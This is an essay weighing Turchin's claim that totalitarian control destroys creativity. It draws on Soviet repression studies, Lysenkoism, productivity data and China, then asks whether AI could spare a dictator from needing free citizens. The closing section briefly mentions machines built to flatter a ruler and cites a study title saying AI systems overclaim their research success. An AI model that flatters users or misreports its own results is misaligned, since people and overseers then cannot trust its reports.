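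Sometimes people did reverse themselves in public. The Spectator (1976) recalled that after the trial of the writers Andrei Sinyavsky and Yuli Daniel in 1966, collective protests appeared with tens and hundreds of signatures. Some of the signers had publicly condemned the novelist Boris Pasternak a few years earlier for a lesser offence. They may have been ashamed of their words at the time, or they may have changed their minds later. We can't tell which from the signatures alone.

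### How everyone can obey when hardly anyone wants to

Social pressure can lead people to publicly express views they don't hold, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. In his model, set out at length in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), each person weighs the discomfort of lying against the danger of speaking honestly. The danger falls as more people speak out, so each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak out before he will. This threshold falls if he becomes angrier or less afraid.

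Suppose a laboratory director asks ten researchers to sign a letter denouncing a colleague. Each will refuse only if enough of the others do, and the numbers they require are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Nobody refuses, because the boldest two are each waiting for somebody else to go first. But if all ten had refused, each would see nine others refusing, and nobody would have a reason to give in. The same ten people, with the same opinions and fears, can therefore produce a unanimous denunciation or a unanimous refusal.

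In the best version of Turchin's idea, people's thresholds for refusing to sign may have been so high under Stalin that everyone would have signed regardless of what others did. When the terror ended, the thresholds fell and a general refusal became possible, but everyone kept signing because everyone had signed the last time.

If the boldest researcher decides to refuse regardless of what the others do, her threshold falls from 1 to 0, and what happens next depends on her colleagues. Laboratory B differs from laboratory A in only one person, who needs to see two refusals before he refuses, while his counterpart in A needs to see one.

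| | Thresholds before | Refusals before | Thresholds after | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Laboratory B | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |

In laboratory A, her refusal brings in the person with a threshold of 1, those two refusals bring in the next person, and so on until all ten have refused. In laboratory B, everyone else needs to see at least two refusals before joining, so she is the only one who refuses. Before she acted, the two laboratories looked identical to both the director and the researchers.

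Kuran used this model to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including people who took part in them. But nobody can measure thresholds in advance, so the model is compatible with both an uprising and another thirty years of quiet. Ten sincere believers and ten frightened sceptics would all sign the letter, so to tell the two groups apart, one has to see what they do when the danger changes.

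### Stalin's arrests and later elections

Zhukov and Talibova studied whether the terror still affected voter turnout half a century later. They used 2.65 million arrest records collected by the Russian human rights organization Memorial, and found approximate locations for 2.3 million of them. They divided Russia into squares of 25 by 25 kilometres and compared the number of people the police had sent to the camps from each square with voter turnout there in six national elections from 2003 to 2012.

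A simple comparison could mislead, because Stalin's police may have arrested more people in places that were already hostile to Moscow. Zhukov and Talibova therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affected the number of arrests but should have no other influence on voting today. They chose the distance to the railway and to the nearest camp. The police moved prisoners by train, so they could send more people to the camps from places near a line. 77 percent of the track in use when Stalin died had been built before the revolution.

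In the 2012 presidential election, turnout was up to 0.73 standard deviations lower, or 8.5 percent of the local electorate, where repression had been one standard deviation higher. (A standard deviation measures how much places typically differ from the average.) Turnout was lower where repression had been higher in all six elections. However, neighbouring squares tend to vote alike, so the 7,026 squares provide much less evidence than the same number of independent observations would. When Zhukov and Talibova corrected for this by using 391 much larger squares, they got a smaller, safer estimate of between 0.24 and 0.34 standard deviations.

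The railways are the weakest part of the design, since they affected towns in many ways besides making arrests easier. Zhukov and Talibova reply that towns near the railway are richer today, and that richer places in Russia tend to vote more, so this bias should hide the effect of repression rather than create it. Fraud also distorts the data. One precinct reported 107 percent turnout in 2012, and extreme ballot stuffing was more common where there had been less repression, which exaggerates the effect. When Zhukov and Talibova kept only the places where such fraud was very unlikely, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

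Zhukov and Talibova think that people in heavily repressed places learned to stay out of politics. Stalin's law on counter-revolutionary crimes punished innocuous remarks and even the failure to report someone else's, so showing loyalty did not protect people. But nearly everyone voted in Soviet elections, and officials treated staying at home as a sign of disloyalty, so a person still acting on Soviet fears might be expected to vote. Russian officials in the 2000s also wanted a high turnout, and Zhukov and Talibova found that places with more arrests under Stalin gave less support to Putin. Some of the people who stayed at home may have been resentful rather than afraid.

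The same pattern appears in Ukrainian elections from 2004 to 2014, under presidents who leaned towards the West and one who leaned towards Russia, so hostility to Putin can't be the whole explanation. But this evidence is limited, because Memorial's archive holds only about 40,000 cases from Ukraine. Lost trust is another possible explanation. Nikolova, Popova and Otrachshenko (2022), in *Stalin and the Origins of Mistrust*, found that people in the former Soviet Union who live near the sites of old labour camps trust other people and institutions less. The terror evidently had a lasting effect, though that effect may not have been fear. Low turnout also can't show that earlier loyalty was a pretence, since someone who doesn't vote expresses no preference, true or false.

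### Famine, loyalty and opposition in Ukraine

Rozenas and Zhukov (2019), in *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty*, came closer to testing for pretence, because they compared the same places when opposing Moscow was dangerous and when it was not. They studied the famine of 1932–34, which killed more than three million people in Soviet Ukraine. When the harvest failed, officials treated missing grain as sabotage, took food from peasants' homes, and stopped peasants from leaving to look for more.

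Rozenas and Zhukov's data cover 386 districts. Bad weather in 1931 and 1932 made the famine worse in some districts than in others, so they used weather as an instrument for the famine's severity. Survivors still blamed the state, and in a 2017 survey, people in districts that had suffered worse weather were more likely to call the famine genocide and less likely to blame crop failure.

The table gives the effect, in standard deviations, of doubling a district's famine death rate. Positive numbers mean more opposition to Moscow or its allies.

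| Behaviour | Danger of punishment by Moscow | Simple comparison | Using the weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of support for Soviet partisans, 1941–44 | Mostly low | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Votes against the official candidate, 1946–58 | High | −0.44 | −0.45 |
| Anti-Soviet protests, 1987–91 | Mostly low | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Votes against pro-Russian parties, 2002–14 | Low | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Protests under President Yanukovych, 2009–13 | Low | 0.05 | 0.50 |

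The districts that starved most helped Soviet partisans least during the German occupation, voted more loyally than others once Stalin was back in control, and joined protests against Soviet rule when it weakened. This pattern is hard to explain if the famine made people either loyal or openly rebellious.

The timing within each period fits too. In 1941, opposition to the partisans was strongest in the districts that had suffered most. The difference faded as the Red Army won at Stalingrad and Kursk in 1943, and by 1944 it had reversed. The effect of the famine on protests peaked in the winter of 1989–90, when the share of Soviet protests that ended in arrests had fallen from 14 percent to 2 percent. The effect weakened late in 1990, as arrests became more common again.

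The 2017 survey of 1,246 people in eastern Ukraine found something similar among individuals. In towns that pro-Russian separatists had never held, people who had lost relatives in the famine opposed the armed groups more strongly than their neighbours, by 0.38 points on a five-point scale. In towns that the separatists had held for 90 days, the difference disappeared.

These results have weaknesses. Both findings about protests depend on using weather as an instrument for famine deaths, which it predicts only moderately well, and the simple comparison shows almost no effect. A scarcity of partisan camps is a rough measure of what villagers thought. In the elections of 1946–58, fewer than one Soviet voter in a hundred voted against the only candidate, so the difference there involves very few people. But Rozenas and Zhukov found no such relationship between the weather and later politics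 in western Ukraine, which was outside the Soviet Union in 1933 and escaped the famine. This is what one would expect if the weather affected later politics through the famine.

This is the best evidence for the view that Soviet unity was only outward, at least in the parts of Ukraine that had suffered most. It also counts against a literal reading of Turchin's title. Memory and resentment lasted eighty years, but obedience depended on the current danger, and people changed their behaviour within a year or two when that danger changed. If that was true elsewhere, the quiet of the 1970s had less to do with Stalin than with the KGB officers who were still giving warnings.

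It is less clear that this was true elsewhere. Most Soviet citizens did not live in districts that had lost a large part of their population to hunger, and many had benefited from the system. A Moscow engineer whose peasant parents had sent her to a free university might have had no opposition to hide.

### Yurchak and the people who weren't pretending

The anthropologist Alexei Yurchak, who grew up in Leningrad, objected to dividing Soviet people into those who believed and those who lied. In *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2005), he used interviews, letters and diaries to describe the last generation to reach adulthood under Soviet rule. He argued that after Stalin died, nobody had the authority to decide which ideological language was correct, so officials copied earlier texts to be safe. The phrases became fixed, and almost nobody paid attention to their literal meaning.

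People still came to the meetings and raised their hands. According to Yurchak, though, this was how they showed that they were normal members of the group, and it left them free to pursue their own interests. A raised hand didn't mean agreement with the resolution, but it wasn't exactly a lie either. Local officials of the Komsomol, the party's youth league, wrote the reports their superiors required and then used their position to organize concerts or trips. Other people immersed themselves in rock music, ancient history or theoretical physics. Many sincerely valued equality and education, which they associated with socialism, and found both party activists and dissidents tiresome.

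If Yurchak is right, the unanimity was indeed outward, but Kuran's model misdescribes what people privately thought. The model assumes that a person has an opinion and hides it. Many of Yurchak's subjects had no opinion about the resolution. They weren't waiting for a colleague to refuse first, because they had no wish to refuse.

Yurchak's account also weakens Turchin's portrait of the totalitarian person, since people could perform the rituals and remain lively and inventive. But they were inventive mostly in matters the state didn't care about, and they knew where the limits were. Someone who has learned never to think about a forbidden subject may honestly report that he was not afraid. Fear could have set the limits within which these people felt at ease, and interviews about their daily lives might not reveal it. Yurchak's sources were also disproportionately young, urban and educated,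 and he interviewed many of them after the Soviet Union collapsed, so they spoke with hindsight.

### Gudkov and the return of old habits

The sociologist Lev Gudkov, of the Levada Center, an independent Russian polling organization, takes a much darker view of the same kind of adaptation. In *Recurrent totalitarianism and Russia's conservative shift* (2022), an essay on his own book, Gudkov wrote of "the inertia of totalitarian culture", a phrase very close to Turchin's title. He described how Russians cope with a repressive state through hypocrisy, doublethink and displays of loyalty, and avoid politics because they think they can't affect it. He also reported that Russia ranks near the bottom in international surveys of trust and solidarity.

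However, he attributes these habits to people adapting to institutions that still existed, rather than to inertia. After 1991 Russia kept its security services, courts and prosecutors largely intact, and they went on training their successors in closed academies. Unlike some of its neighbours, Russia did not bar former Soviet officials from public posts. His explanation agrees with Rozenas and Zhukov, who also traced obedience to a present threat, and it implies that the habits would weaken if the institutions changed.

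Gudkov thinks some of the loyalty is sincere. He describes nationalist enthusiasm after the annexation of Crimea in 2014, which government propaganda built on resentment over the Soviet collapse. His evidence comes mainly from opinion polls, and frightened people may lie to pollsters. He acknowledges that polls are not the best way to study a whole society, but says Russian researchers have little else.

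Researchers have used list experiments to estimate political support when people may be afraid to answer honestly. They show half of the people in a survey a list of three politicians and ask how many of them they support, without asking which. The other half see the same list with Vladimir Putin added. If the averages are 1.1 and 1.9, about 80 percent of people support Putin, although no individual has revealed an opinion about him. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach, Marquardt and Reuter, 2017) reports list experiments from early 2015 that found support of about 80 percent, within ten points of what people said when asked directly. When the same researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, the gap was between 9 and 23 points, but the method also gave low figures for people about whom nobody had much reason to lie, so part of the gap may be measurement error. At least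 in 2015, most of the approval seems to have been real. No one ran such an experiment in the Soviet Union, but the Russian result is a reason not to assume that nearly all Soviet citizens were pretending.

Russians have since had more reason to be careful. Kolesnikov (2025), in the newspaper column *The Surrender and Demise of the Post-Soviet Person*, noted that many private clinics had stopped offering abortions before anyone forced them to, because they assumed that officials would eventually close them. People at those clinics did not need to remember Stalin to act this way, because knowing that the state could shut them down was enough.

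## Soviet evidence on whether central control destroys creativity

Turchin thought that by silencing its citizens, the Soviet state lost the ideas they might have had. On 19 March 1970 he, Sakharov and Medvedev wrote to Leonid Brezhnev, Alexei Kosygin and Nikolai Podgorny, who headed the party, the government and the Supreme Soviet. They blamed the country's technical lag on the lack of free discussion. The evidence only partly supports them. Political control ruined Soviet genetics, and economic growth slowed for decades. But Soviet mathematicians and physicists did excellent work under the same rulers, the economy grew fastest in the years closest to Stalin's terror, and China, a one-party state, now leads the world in much of scientific research.

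### The letter of March 1970

In their *Letter to party and government leaders* (1970), Sakharov, Turchin and Medvedev wrote that the newer a technology was, the further the Soviet Union lagged behind the United States. The country was ahead in coal, behind in oil, gas and electricity, and ten years behind in chemistry. It had hundreds of times less computing power, and the gap in the use of computers in the economy was too large to measure. It had launched the first satellite, but Americans had been first on the moon.

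The three men attributed this lag to the way information moved. Officials classified bad news in case hostile propagandists used it, and they restricted contact with foreigners. Leaders received incomplete, smoothed-over reports. Managers below them had neither the facts nor the authority to act, and those who professed loyalty won promotion over those who were good at their jobs. They compared the economy to a road junction. A policeman can direct the traffic while there are few cars, but once there are many, the junction has to be widened, because fining the drivers or replacing the policeman won't clear the jam.

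Sakharov, Turchin and Medvedev made a more careful claim than Turchin's statement that totalitarianism is doomed to rot. They left open whether Stalin's methods had harmed the economy in its early stages. They argued that coercion had become the main obstacle only with the "second industrial revolution", because a complex economy needs the creative participation of millions of people.

They proposed fifteen steps over four or five years, although A Chronicle of Current Events counted fourteen in its summary. The steps included an amnesty for political prisoners, an end to censorship and to the jamming of foreign radio, elections with several candidates for each seat, and freedom for firms to make their own decisions about production and staff. The party would keep its leading role. Without such reforms, they expected the country to decline into "a second-rate provincial power".

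The three dissidents also insisted that socialism was not at fault. According to the Andrei Sakharov Foundation's *56th anniversary of Letter of the Three* (2026), Sakharov once asked Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's police chief, why the Soviet Union was always catching up. The foundation interprets Beria's reply as essentially meaning that markets in a free country got better results. If that interpretation is right, Beria was more willing than the dissidents to blame the economic system.

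Genetics is a better test of whether central control destroys creativity than a comparison with the United States. The Soviet state banned genetics for years and then allowed it again, so one can compare the field before, during and after the ban. A comparison with the United States can't settle the question, because the two countries differed in much more than censorship. The Americans and their allies also restricted sales of advanced computers to the Soviet bloc.

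### Genetics under Lysenko

The Soviet state supported genetics generously in the early 1920s. When the English geneticist William Bateson visited his former student Nikolai Vavilov in 1925, he found 400 research stations with around 20,000 workers, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*. Vavilov travelled to about 50 countries to collect seeds for plant breeding.

Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, promised faster results by chilling the seeds of winter crops and sowing them in spring. He claimed this would greatly increase yields and change the plants' heredity. Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019), in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, recount that experts advised thorough testing first. But the government, which faced hunger after forcing peasants into collective farms, ordered the technique's immediate use in 1931. By 1935 it had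 proved laborious and sometimes harmful, because fewer of the seeds sprouted. Lysenko blamed these problems on enemies, which appealed to Stalin.

The state then removed many of Lysenko's opponents. It shot 12 of the 52 full members of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences between 1936 and 1938. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in 1943. Other geneticists continued to teach and to criticize Lysenko until August 1948, when he gave a speech at a session of the academy that Stalin had reviewed in advance. Eight of the 56 speakers at the session defended genetics. Lysenko then announced that the party's Central Committee had approved his report, and three of the eight recanted immediately.

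Only one of them, Joseph Rapoport, never did. He had told the session that biology was close to understanding the nature of genes, and James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA five years later. By then Soviet universities had stopped teaching genetics. They dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors, in the autumn of 1948 alone, and officials destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains. In 1950 similar sessions condemned important work in physiology, cytology and microbiology. Genetics returned to the curriculum only after Khrushchev, who also supported Lysenko, lost power in 1964.

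This is very close to what Turchin predicted. A flourishing science lost its best people and most of a generation of students because the state banned an idea. The state also lost its way of finding out it was wrong. Lysenko promised Stalin 15,000 kilograms of wheat per hectare when farmers usually got 700 or 800. If colleagues had been free to criticize him, a few poor harvests would probably have ended his career.

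Some creativity survived because leading breeders, as Borinskaya and colleagues point out, kept using Vavilov's methods while pretending to use the official ones. Pavel Luk'yanenko, who had bred a rust-resistant wheat by genetic methods, told the 1948 session that he had followed Lysenko's school. But breeders could hardly teach these methods to students, because they had to deny using them.

### Cybernetics and the network that nobody built

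Cybernetics had a milder and stranger history. In 1950 Soviet journalists, under orders to produce more anti-American material, began to mock American enthusiasm for computers. One relied on a single issue of *Time*. Libraries withdrew *Cybernetics*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener's founding book on the subject, and a 1954 philosophical dictionary called the field a "reactionary pseudoscience".

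The campaign against cybernetics consisted of only about ten publications, and engineers kept building computers, which the armed forces wanted. Anatoly Kitov, a military computer scientist, found Wiener's book in the secret library of a design bureau and concluded it was serious science. In 1955, after Stalin's death, he and two colleagues published a defence of cybernetics. By 1961 the party had declared it one of the major tools for creating a communist society. Geneticists and linguists whose own subjects were still under suspicion could now work under the name of cybernetics.

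Much of the Soviet lag in computing seems to have developed after the state had embraced cybernetics, so censorship alone doesn't explain it well. In an interview published in 1964, Wiener said Soviet scientists were generally judged to be slightly behind in hardware and ahead in the theory of automation. He may have been too generous after his warm reception in Moscow. Six years later, Turchin and his co-authors wrote that Soviet computing power was behind by a factor of hundreds.

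The failure of OGAS, a plan for a national computer network, helps explain why. Kitov had proposed in 1959 that civilian planners use the army's computers, and lost his post for it. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, then designed a larger system that would connect a centre in Moscow to as many as 200 regional centres and 20,000 local ones. It would collect economic data from factories and help planners adjust their orders. Glushkov estimated it would cost 20 billion roubles over fifteen years.

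The Politburo considered OGAS on 1 October 1970, about six months after the three men sent their letter. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it, and the leaders approved only a reduced version. Individual ministries then built their own systems, many of which couldn't exchange data. In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), the historian Benjamin Peters blamed the ministries' rivalry over budgets and control of information. The first American network of this kind, ARPANET, had begun in 1969 with Defense Department money.

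In this case, Glushkov was a creative engineer with an ambitious plan, and he was free enough to present it to the Soviet Union's rulers. He failed because powerful officials had reasons to stop him and no competitor could build the network without them. More free speech might have exposed their motives, but it would not have given him another buyer. The network might also have disappointed its users, since much of what planners needed to know was local and never reached any report.

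### Growth and productivity

Economists have to reconstruct Soviet growth from unreliable figures, since managers were judged by their output and had reason to exaggerate it. Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, reports that national income in 1987 was 10.8 times its 1950 level according to official statistics, but 5.8 times according to the CIA. All the estimates show a slowdown. On the CIA's figures, growth fell from nearly 5 percent a year in the 1960s to less than 2 percent by the late 1970s. From 1928 to 1973 the Soviet economy was on course to catch up with the American one eventually, but after 1973 it stopped gaining.

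A country's economy can grow by adding workers and machines or by getting more out of the ones it has. Economists call the latter total factor productivity growth. It is the closest measure of creativity in these data, but a rough one, because it also reflects bad weather, waste and how hard people work.

Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*, found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and education. But they estimated that productivity had grown at a roughly constant rate since 1950. They argued that Soviet planners kept adding machines, which were a poor substitute for workers, so each new machine added less to output. For example, a second lathe is of little use without somebody to run it. Japan and South Korea also invested heavily, but capital could replace labour more easily there.

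Brendan Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found a mistake in the equation and reported that correcting it changed the results substantially. Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, traces the problem to the way the equation let productivity growth differ between decades, which made the level of productivity jump whenever a new decade began. Suppose productivity is *e*^(*gt*), where *t* is the number of years since 1950 and *g* is the growth rate for the current decade. If *g* falls from 3 percent to 1 percent in 1960, productivity immediately drops from *e*^0.3 to *e*^0.1, or by 18 percent. Since nothing like that happened to Soviet output, an equation of this kind fits the data best when the growth rates are nearly equal.

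| | Original estimate | Beare's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth, 1950–59 | 1.09% a year | 2.9% a year |
| 1960–69 | 1.10% | 1.35% |
| 1970–79 | 1.16% | 0.61% |
| 1980–87 | 1.09% | −0.14% |
| Ease of replacing labour with capital (elasticity of substitution) | 0.37 | 0.75 |

In *Reply to Brendan Beare*, Easterly and Fischer (2008) accepted the criticism but held that a modified model still showed that capital could not easily replace labour. According to Saul, productivity growth also declined strongly in this model. The substitution figure is much less certain. Simon recounts in *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition* that Beare thought the data too poor to say almost anything about it. Saul got a figure of 0.69 with different data for output and labour.

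The corrected figures show that the Soviet economy gradually stopped finding better ways to do things, which fits Turchin's argument. But productivity grew fastest in the 1950s, when millions of people were still in the camps or had only just left them, and its growth slowed as the state became less violent. If suppression were the main influence, growth should have sped up as the violence declined.

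This is partly because the 1950s offered unusually good conditions for growth, as a country rebuilding after a war can grow quickly. Harrison thinks the end of this recovery explains the slowdown of the early Brezhnev years but not the stagnation after 1973. The letter of 1970 suggests that the same restrictions did more damage as the economy became more complex. That explanation fits the timing, but so would any other problem that gets worse with complexity, including the difficulty of central planning.

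### Kornai's list of innovations

The Hungarian economist János Kornai looked at new products instead. In *Innovation and Dynamism* (2010) he listed more than eighty innovations since 1917 that had changed everyday life or work, and noted where each was first introduced. The only one he credited to a socialist country was synthetic rubber, which the Soviet Union began producing in 1932.

Kornai chose the items himself, and most are civilian goods, such as tea bags, a sector that Soviet planners neglected. Someone more interested in energy might have included the nuclear reactor at Obninsk, which in 1954 became the first to supply electricity to a public grid. The capitalist countries were also richer and more numerous, but a rough calculation suggests that size alone can't account for the result. If the socialist countries had produced a tenth of the world's innovations, a random list of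 80 would include at most one of theirs about once in 460 tries. If they had produced a twentieth, that would happen about once in 12 tries. So the list is good evidence that the socialist countries were weak in consumer innovation, but not that they produced almost none.

It is weaker evidence that their people lacked ideas. Kornai distinguished invention from innovation, which requires someone to produce the invention and get people to use it. One of his examples is Marcell Jánosi, a Hungarian engineer who designed a small floppy disk in a hard case in the 1970s. Hungarian officials didn't mass-produce it on any scale or keep up the patent, and foreign companies later made a fortune from similar disks. Kornai thought capitalism did better because many people could try something without permission, banks and investors would finance risky projects, and success could make an innovator very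 rich. A Soviet factory manager who introduced a new process risked missing his production target and gained little if it worked.

### Mathematicians, physicists and prisoners

Seven Soviet physicists won Nobel Prizes between 1958 and 1978. Soviet mathematicians were at least as distinguished. Sergei Novikov won a Fields Medal in 1970 and Grigory Margulis in 1978, though the authorities let neither travel abroad to collect it. Both grew up under Soviet rule, so the country's success did not depend only on talent from before the revolution.

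Some engineers even did original work as prisoners. The police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937, and he and his team designed the Tu-2 bomber in a prison design bureau, or *sharashka*. Sergei Korolev worked there too, after months in a labour camp that nearly killed him. He later led the design of the rocket that launched the first satellite in 1957 and Yuri Gagarin in 1961.

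These cases show that people can create under coercion, but not that coercion helped. The state shot the director and the chief engineer of the institute where Korolev had worked on rockets, and it might easily have lost Korolev too. He had been free for thirteen years when he launched a satellite. The prisoners working under Tupolev had no say in whether to build an aircraft, but they could argue about how to build it.

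### China

In 1970 Sakharov, Turchin and Medvedev warned that the Soviet Union must at least maintain its technical lead over China, whose "totalitarian nationalism" they feared. China was then in the Cultural Revolution, and most of its universities had stopped admitting students in the usual way. Half a century later, China is the hardest case for Turchin's prediction.

The Nature Index counts contributions to papers in selected leading journals in the natural and health sciences. In its 2025 tables, which cover papers from 2024, China's share was about 32,100 papers and the United States' was about 22,100. Eight of the ten leading institutions were Chinese. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which tracks the most cited tenth of papers, reported in December 2025 that China led in 66 of 74 important technologies. China also entered the top ten of the UN intellectual property agency's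 Global Innovation Index in September 2025.

China has about four times as many people as the United States, so Americans produced nearly three times as many of the indexed papers per person. Chinese universities have paid researchers for publications and citations, which can inflate both. Counting papers also doesn't separate new ideas from competent extensions of old ones, which Turchin would not have called creative. But anyone who discounts the Chinese figures for these reasons would still have to explain a very large change, because the United States led in most of the technologies that the Australian institute tracks at the start of this century.

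A defender of Turchin could say that China succeeded because it became freer. After 1978 it permitted private companies, sent many students abroad and let scientists work with foreign colleagues. These changes surely explain much of its success. But under Xi Jinping, who took power in 2012, the party tightened its control over universities, the press and private business, and Chinese research continued to rise. Some of the country's successful technology companies sell surveillance tools to the state. If political repression quickly stifled new ideas, some sign of it should have appeared by now. The effect may still appear later, since scientists in their fifties today began their careers in a more open country.

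### Whether islands of freedom are enough

One could reply on Turchin's behalf that these states gave some scientists a freedom they denied to everyone else, and the Soviet case offers good evidence for this. Party ideologists planned a session to condemn relativity and quantum physics, like the one on genetics, and Borinskaya and colleagues write that only the military importance of nuclear research prevented it. Physicists later used their position to protect others. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including heads of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter against Lysenko's dominance. From 1956 geneticists set up laboratories inside physics institutes, where Lysenko had less power.

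Someone would have to measure a field's freedom separately from its results, or this reply could be used to explain away every success. They could ask, for instance, whether researchers could choose their problems, read foreign journals, and contradict their director or the party's preferred theory without losing their jobs. The reply would be wrong if fields that scored badly on all of these produced as much original work as freer fields with similar money and talent, and kept doing so after the scientists who had trained in better times retired. Lysenko's biology scored badly and produced very little, but one field does not establish a rule.

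Even if the reply is right, it defends only part of Turchin's prediction, because a ruler can leave his physicists free to argue about physics and nothing else. To show that such a state must decay, Turchin would need evidence that the islands of freedom eventually shrink, or that they spread until the state is no longer totalitarian. Sakharov is an example of freedom spreading. The state gave him unusual freedom and privileges so that he would design hydrogen bombs, and he became one of its most famous critics. But the state exiled him to Gorky in 1980, and most weapons scientists never joined his dissent.

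### What brought the Soviet Union down

The Soviet Union did fall, but a loss of creativity was at most one cause among several. Central planning is the hardest to separate from political repression, because the same party was responsible for both, but other countries help to distinguish their effects. South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships with largely private economies for most of the period when they industrialized, and their companies learned new technologies quickly. From the late 1960s, Hungary allowed more open discussion than the Soviet Union, but its economy remained mostly state-owned and still lagged. These cases suggest that planning did more economic damage than repression. If so, the three men were wrong to say that the economic system was not at fault, although the independent firms they proposed would have loosened it considerably.

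The Soviet Union spent a far larger share of its national income on the military than the United States did, and the military also took many of its best engineers. Easterly and Fischer found some evidence that military spending "modestly contributed" to the decline, while Saul describes their result as not very significant. Since spending had been high for decades, it can't easily explain why the state fell in 1991.

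Oil prices explain the timing better. The Soviet Union paid for imported grain and machinery largely with oil and gas, and the world price of oil fell by about half in 1986. Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's economic reforms after the collapse, argued in *Collapse of an Empire* (2007) that the price drop left the government with debts it couldn't pay. High prices in the 1970s had probably also hidden some of the economy's weakness, giving Soviet leaders less reason to reform.

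None of this made collapse inevitable. Harrison concludes that when Brezhnev died in 1982 the economy had serious problems but "was not yet a hopeless case". North Korea has survived a much worse economy and a famine. The Soviet state broke up after Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, allowed open criticism and contested elections. Nationalists in the republics used both to demand independence, and in December 1991 more than 90 percent of voters in Ukraine chose to leave.

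Sakharov, Turchin and Medvedev had partly foreseen this in their 1970 letter. They warned that if the party did not lead democratization itself, movements for it in the republics would inevitably become nationalist. They also expected reform from above to strengthen the party. Fifteen years or more later, Gorbachev tried many of the measures they had recommended, and the party lost power within six years. They had warned that in a few years it might be too late, so his failure doesn't prove them wrong about 1970. But the Soviet Union fell while its rulers were relaxing their control over people, and a state that had kept that control might have gone on stagnating for much longer.

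## Whether AI removes the weakness Turchin saw in centralized power

Soviet rulers depended on their subjects for new ideas, obedience and information. Turchin based his forecast of decay only on the need for new ideas. If machines can supply all three, a ruler loses most of his practical reasons for tolerating free people. The theoretical case that AI could do this is fairly strong for ideas and obedience but weaker for information, because a ruler who punishes officials for bad news may also have his machines built to please him.

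### What Turchin wrote about machines

Turchin expected machines to free people from uncreative work. In the last chapter of *The Phenomenon of Science*, he observed that creative successes create a lot of this work. After someone designs a pyramid, thousands of slaves have to build it, and after someone works out how the planets move, people have to do thousands of sums to predict their positions. Once people have worked out the system behind an activity, they can in principle hand it to a machine and move on to whatever still requires creativity. That too becomes routine in time, so the boundary between creative and uncreative work is "steadily crawling upward".

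He thought language was the main obstacle, because machines could take over only what people had expressed in completely formal terms. As scientists formalized more of their work, he expected computers to sort and store information, then run experiments, and eventually devise them. He also expected automatic factories sooner or later.

Turchin gave no reason why people should always find a higher level to move up to. If the boundary keeps rising, it may rise past them. He came close to this idea when he wondered whether some other form of life would continue the development of the cosmos, but he seems to have meant life elsewhere, not computers.

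The danger Turchin did see was the growing manipulation of desires, but in the chapter he didn't connect it with computers or discuss a government that rules through them. Asking whether AI could rescue totalitarianism therefore extends his argument to a case he had not considered. Heylighen applied the idea of a metasystem transition to computer networks and expected them to make society freer.

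### Whether machines can create

Turchin's definition of creativity allows for a creative machine. He gave a computer's work as an example of uncreative work, but only when it stays within an existing system of control, and in 1970 a programmer had to spell out nearly every step. He also called creativity free action, and someone could deny that a machine acts freely, but that wouldn't matter to a ruler who wants it to design a better missile.

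Mathematics now offers good evidence that machines can go beyond existing methods. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by its models, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns problems such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Finding the best split of a large network is very hard, so programmers settle for an approximation. The proof implies that for many problems of this kind, finding an approximation even slightly better than the standard method's is as hard as finding the best solution.

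Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist and Aaronson's wife, had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the messages she sent him as she tried to read the machine's version. She found it so badly written that she needed an AI to help her through it, but she also reported that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the codes specialists had used before. Another of the results settled a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, with the opposite answer to the one most experts expected. In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

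Turchin was right that machines would do well where people had formalized the language, and mathematicians have formalized theirs more completely than anyone else. But he expected formalization to separate routine work from creative work and leave the creative work to people. Nearly the opposite happened with the Unique Games proof, where the model supplied the new construction and people had to work out what it had done. When Aaronson wrote, a day after the release, hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs.

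A defender of Turchin could point out that people had chosen the problems. Turchin considered creating higher goals the highest form of creativity, and Khot's conjecture was a human idea. Moshkovitz imagined a "heavenly" future for mathematicians with vision, in which AI would check and carry out their ideas. This difference is real, but it would protect few citizens, because a ruler needs only a few people to choose problems and may believe he is the best person to do it.

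AI does less well when it has to invent a method and nobody has stated exactly what to look for. The research group Epoch AI gave models a machine learning problem that human researchers had recently solved in a paper the models had never seen. The human solution was a training technique in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise*, report that the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

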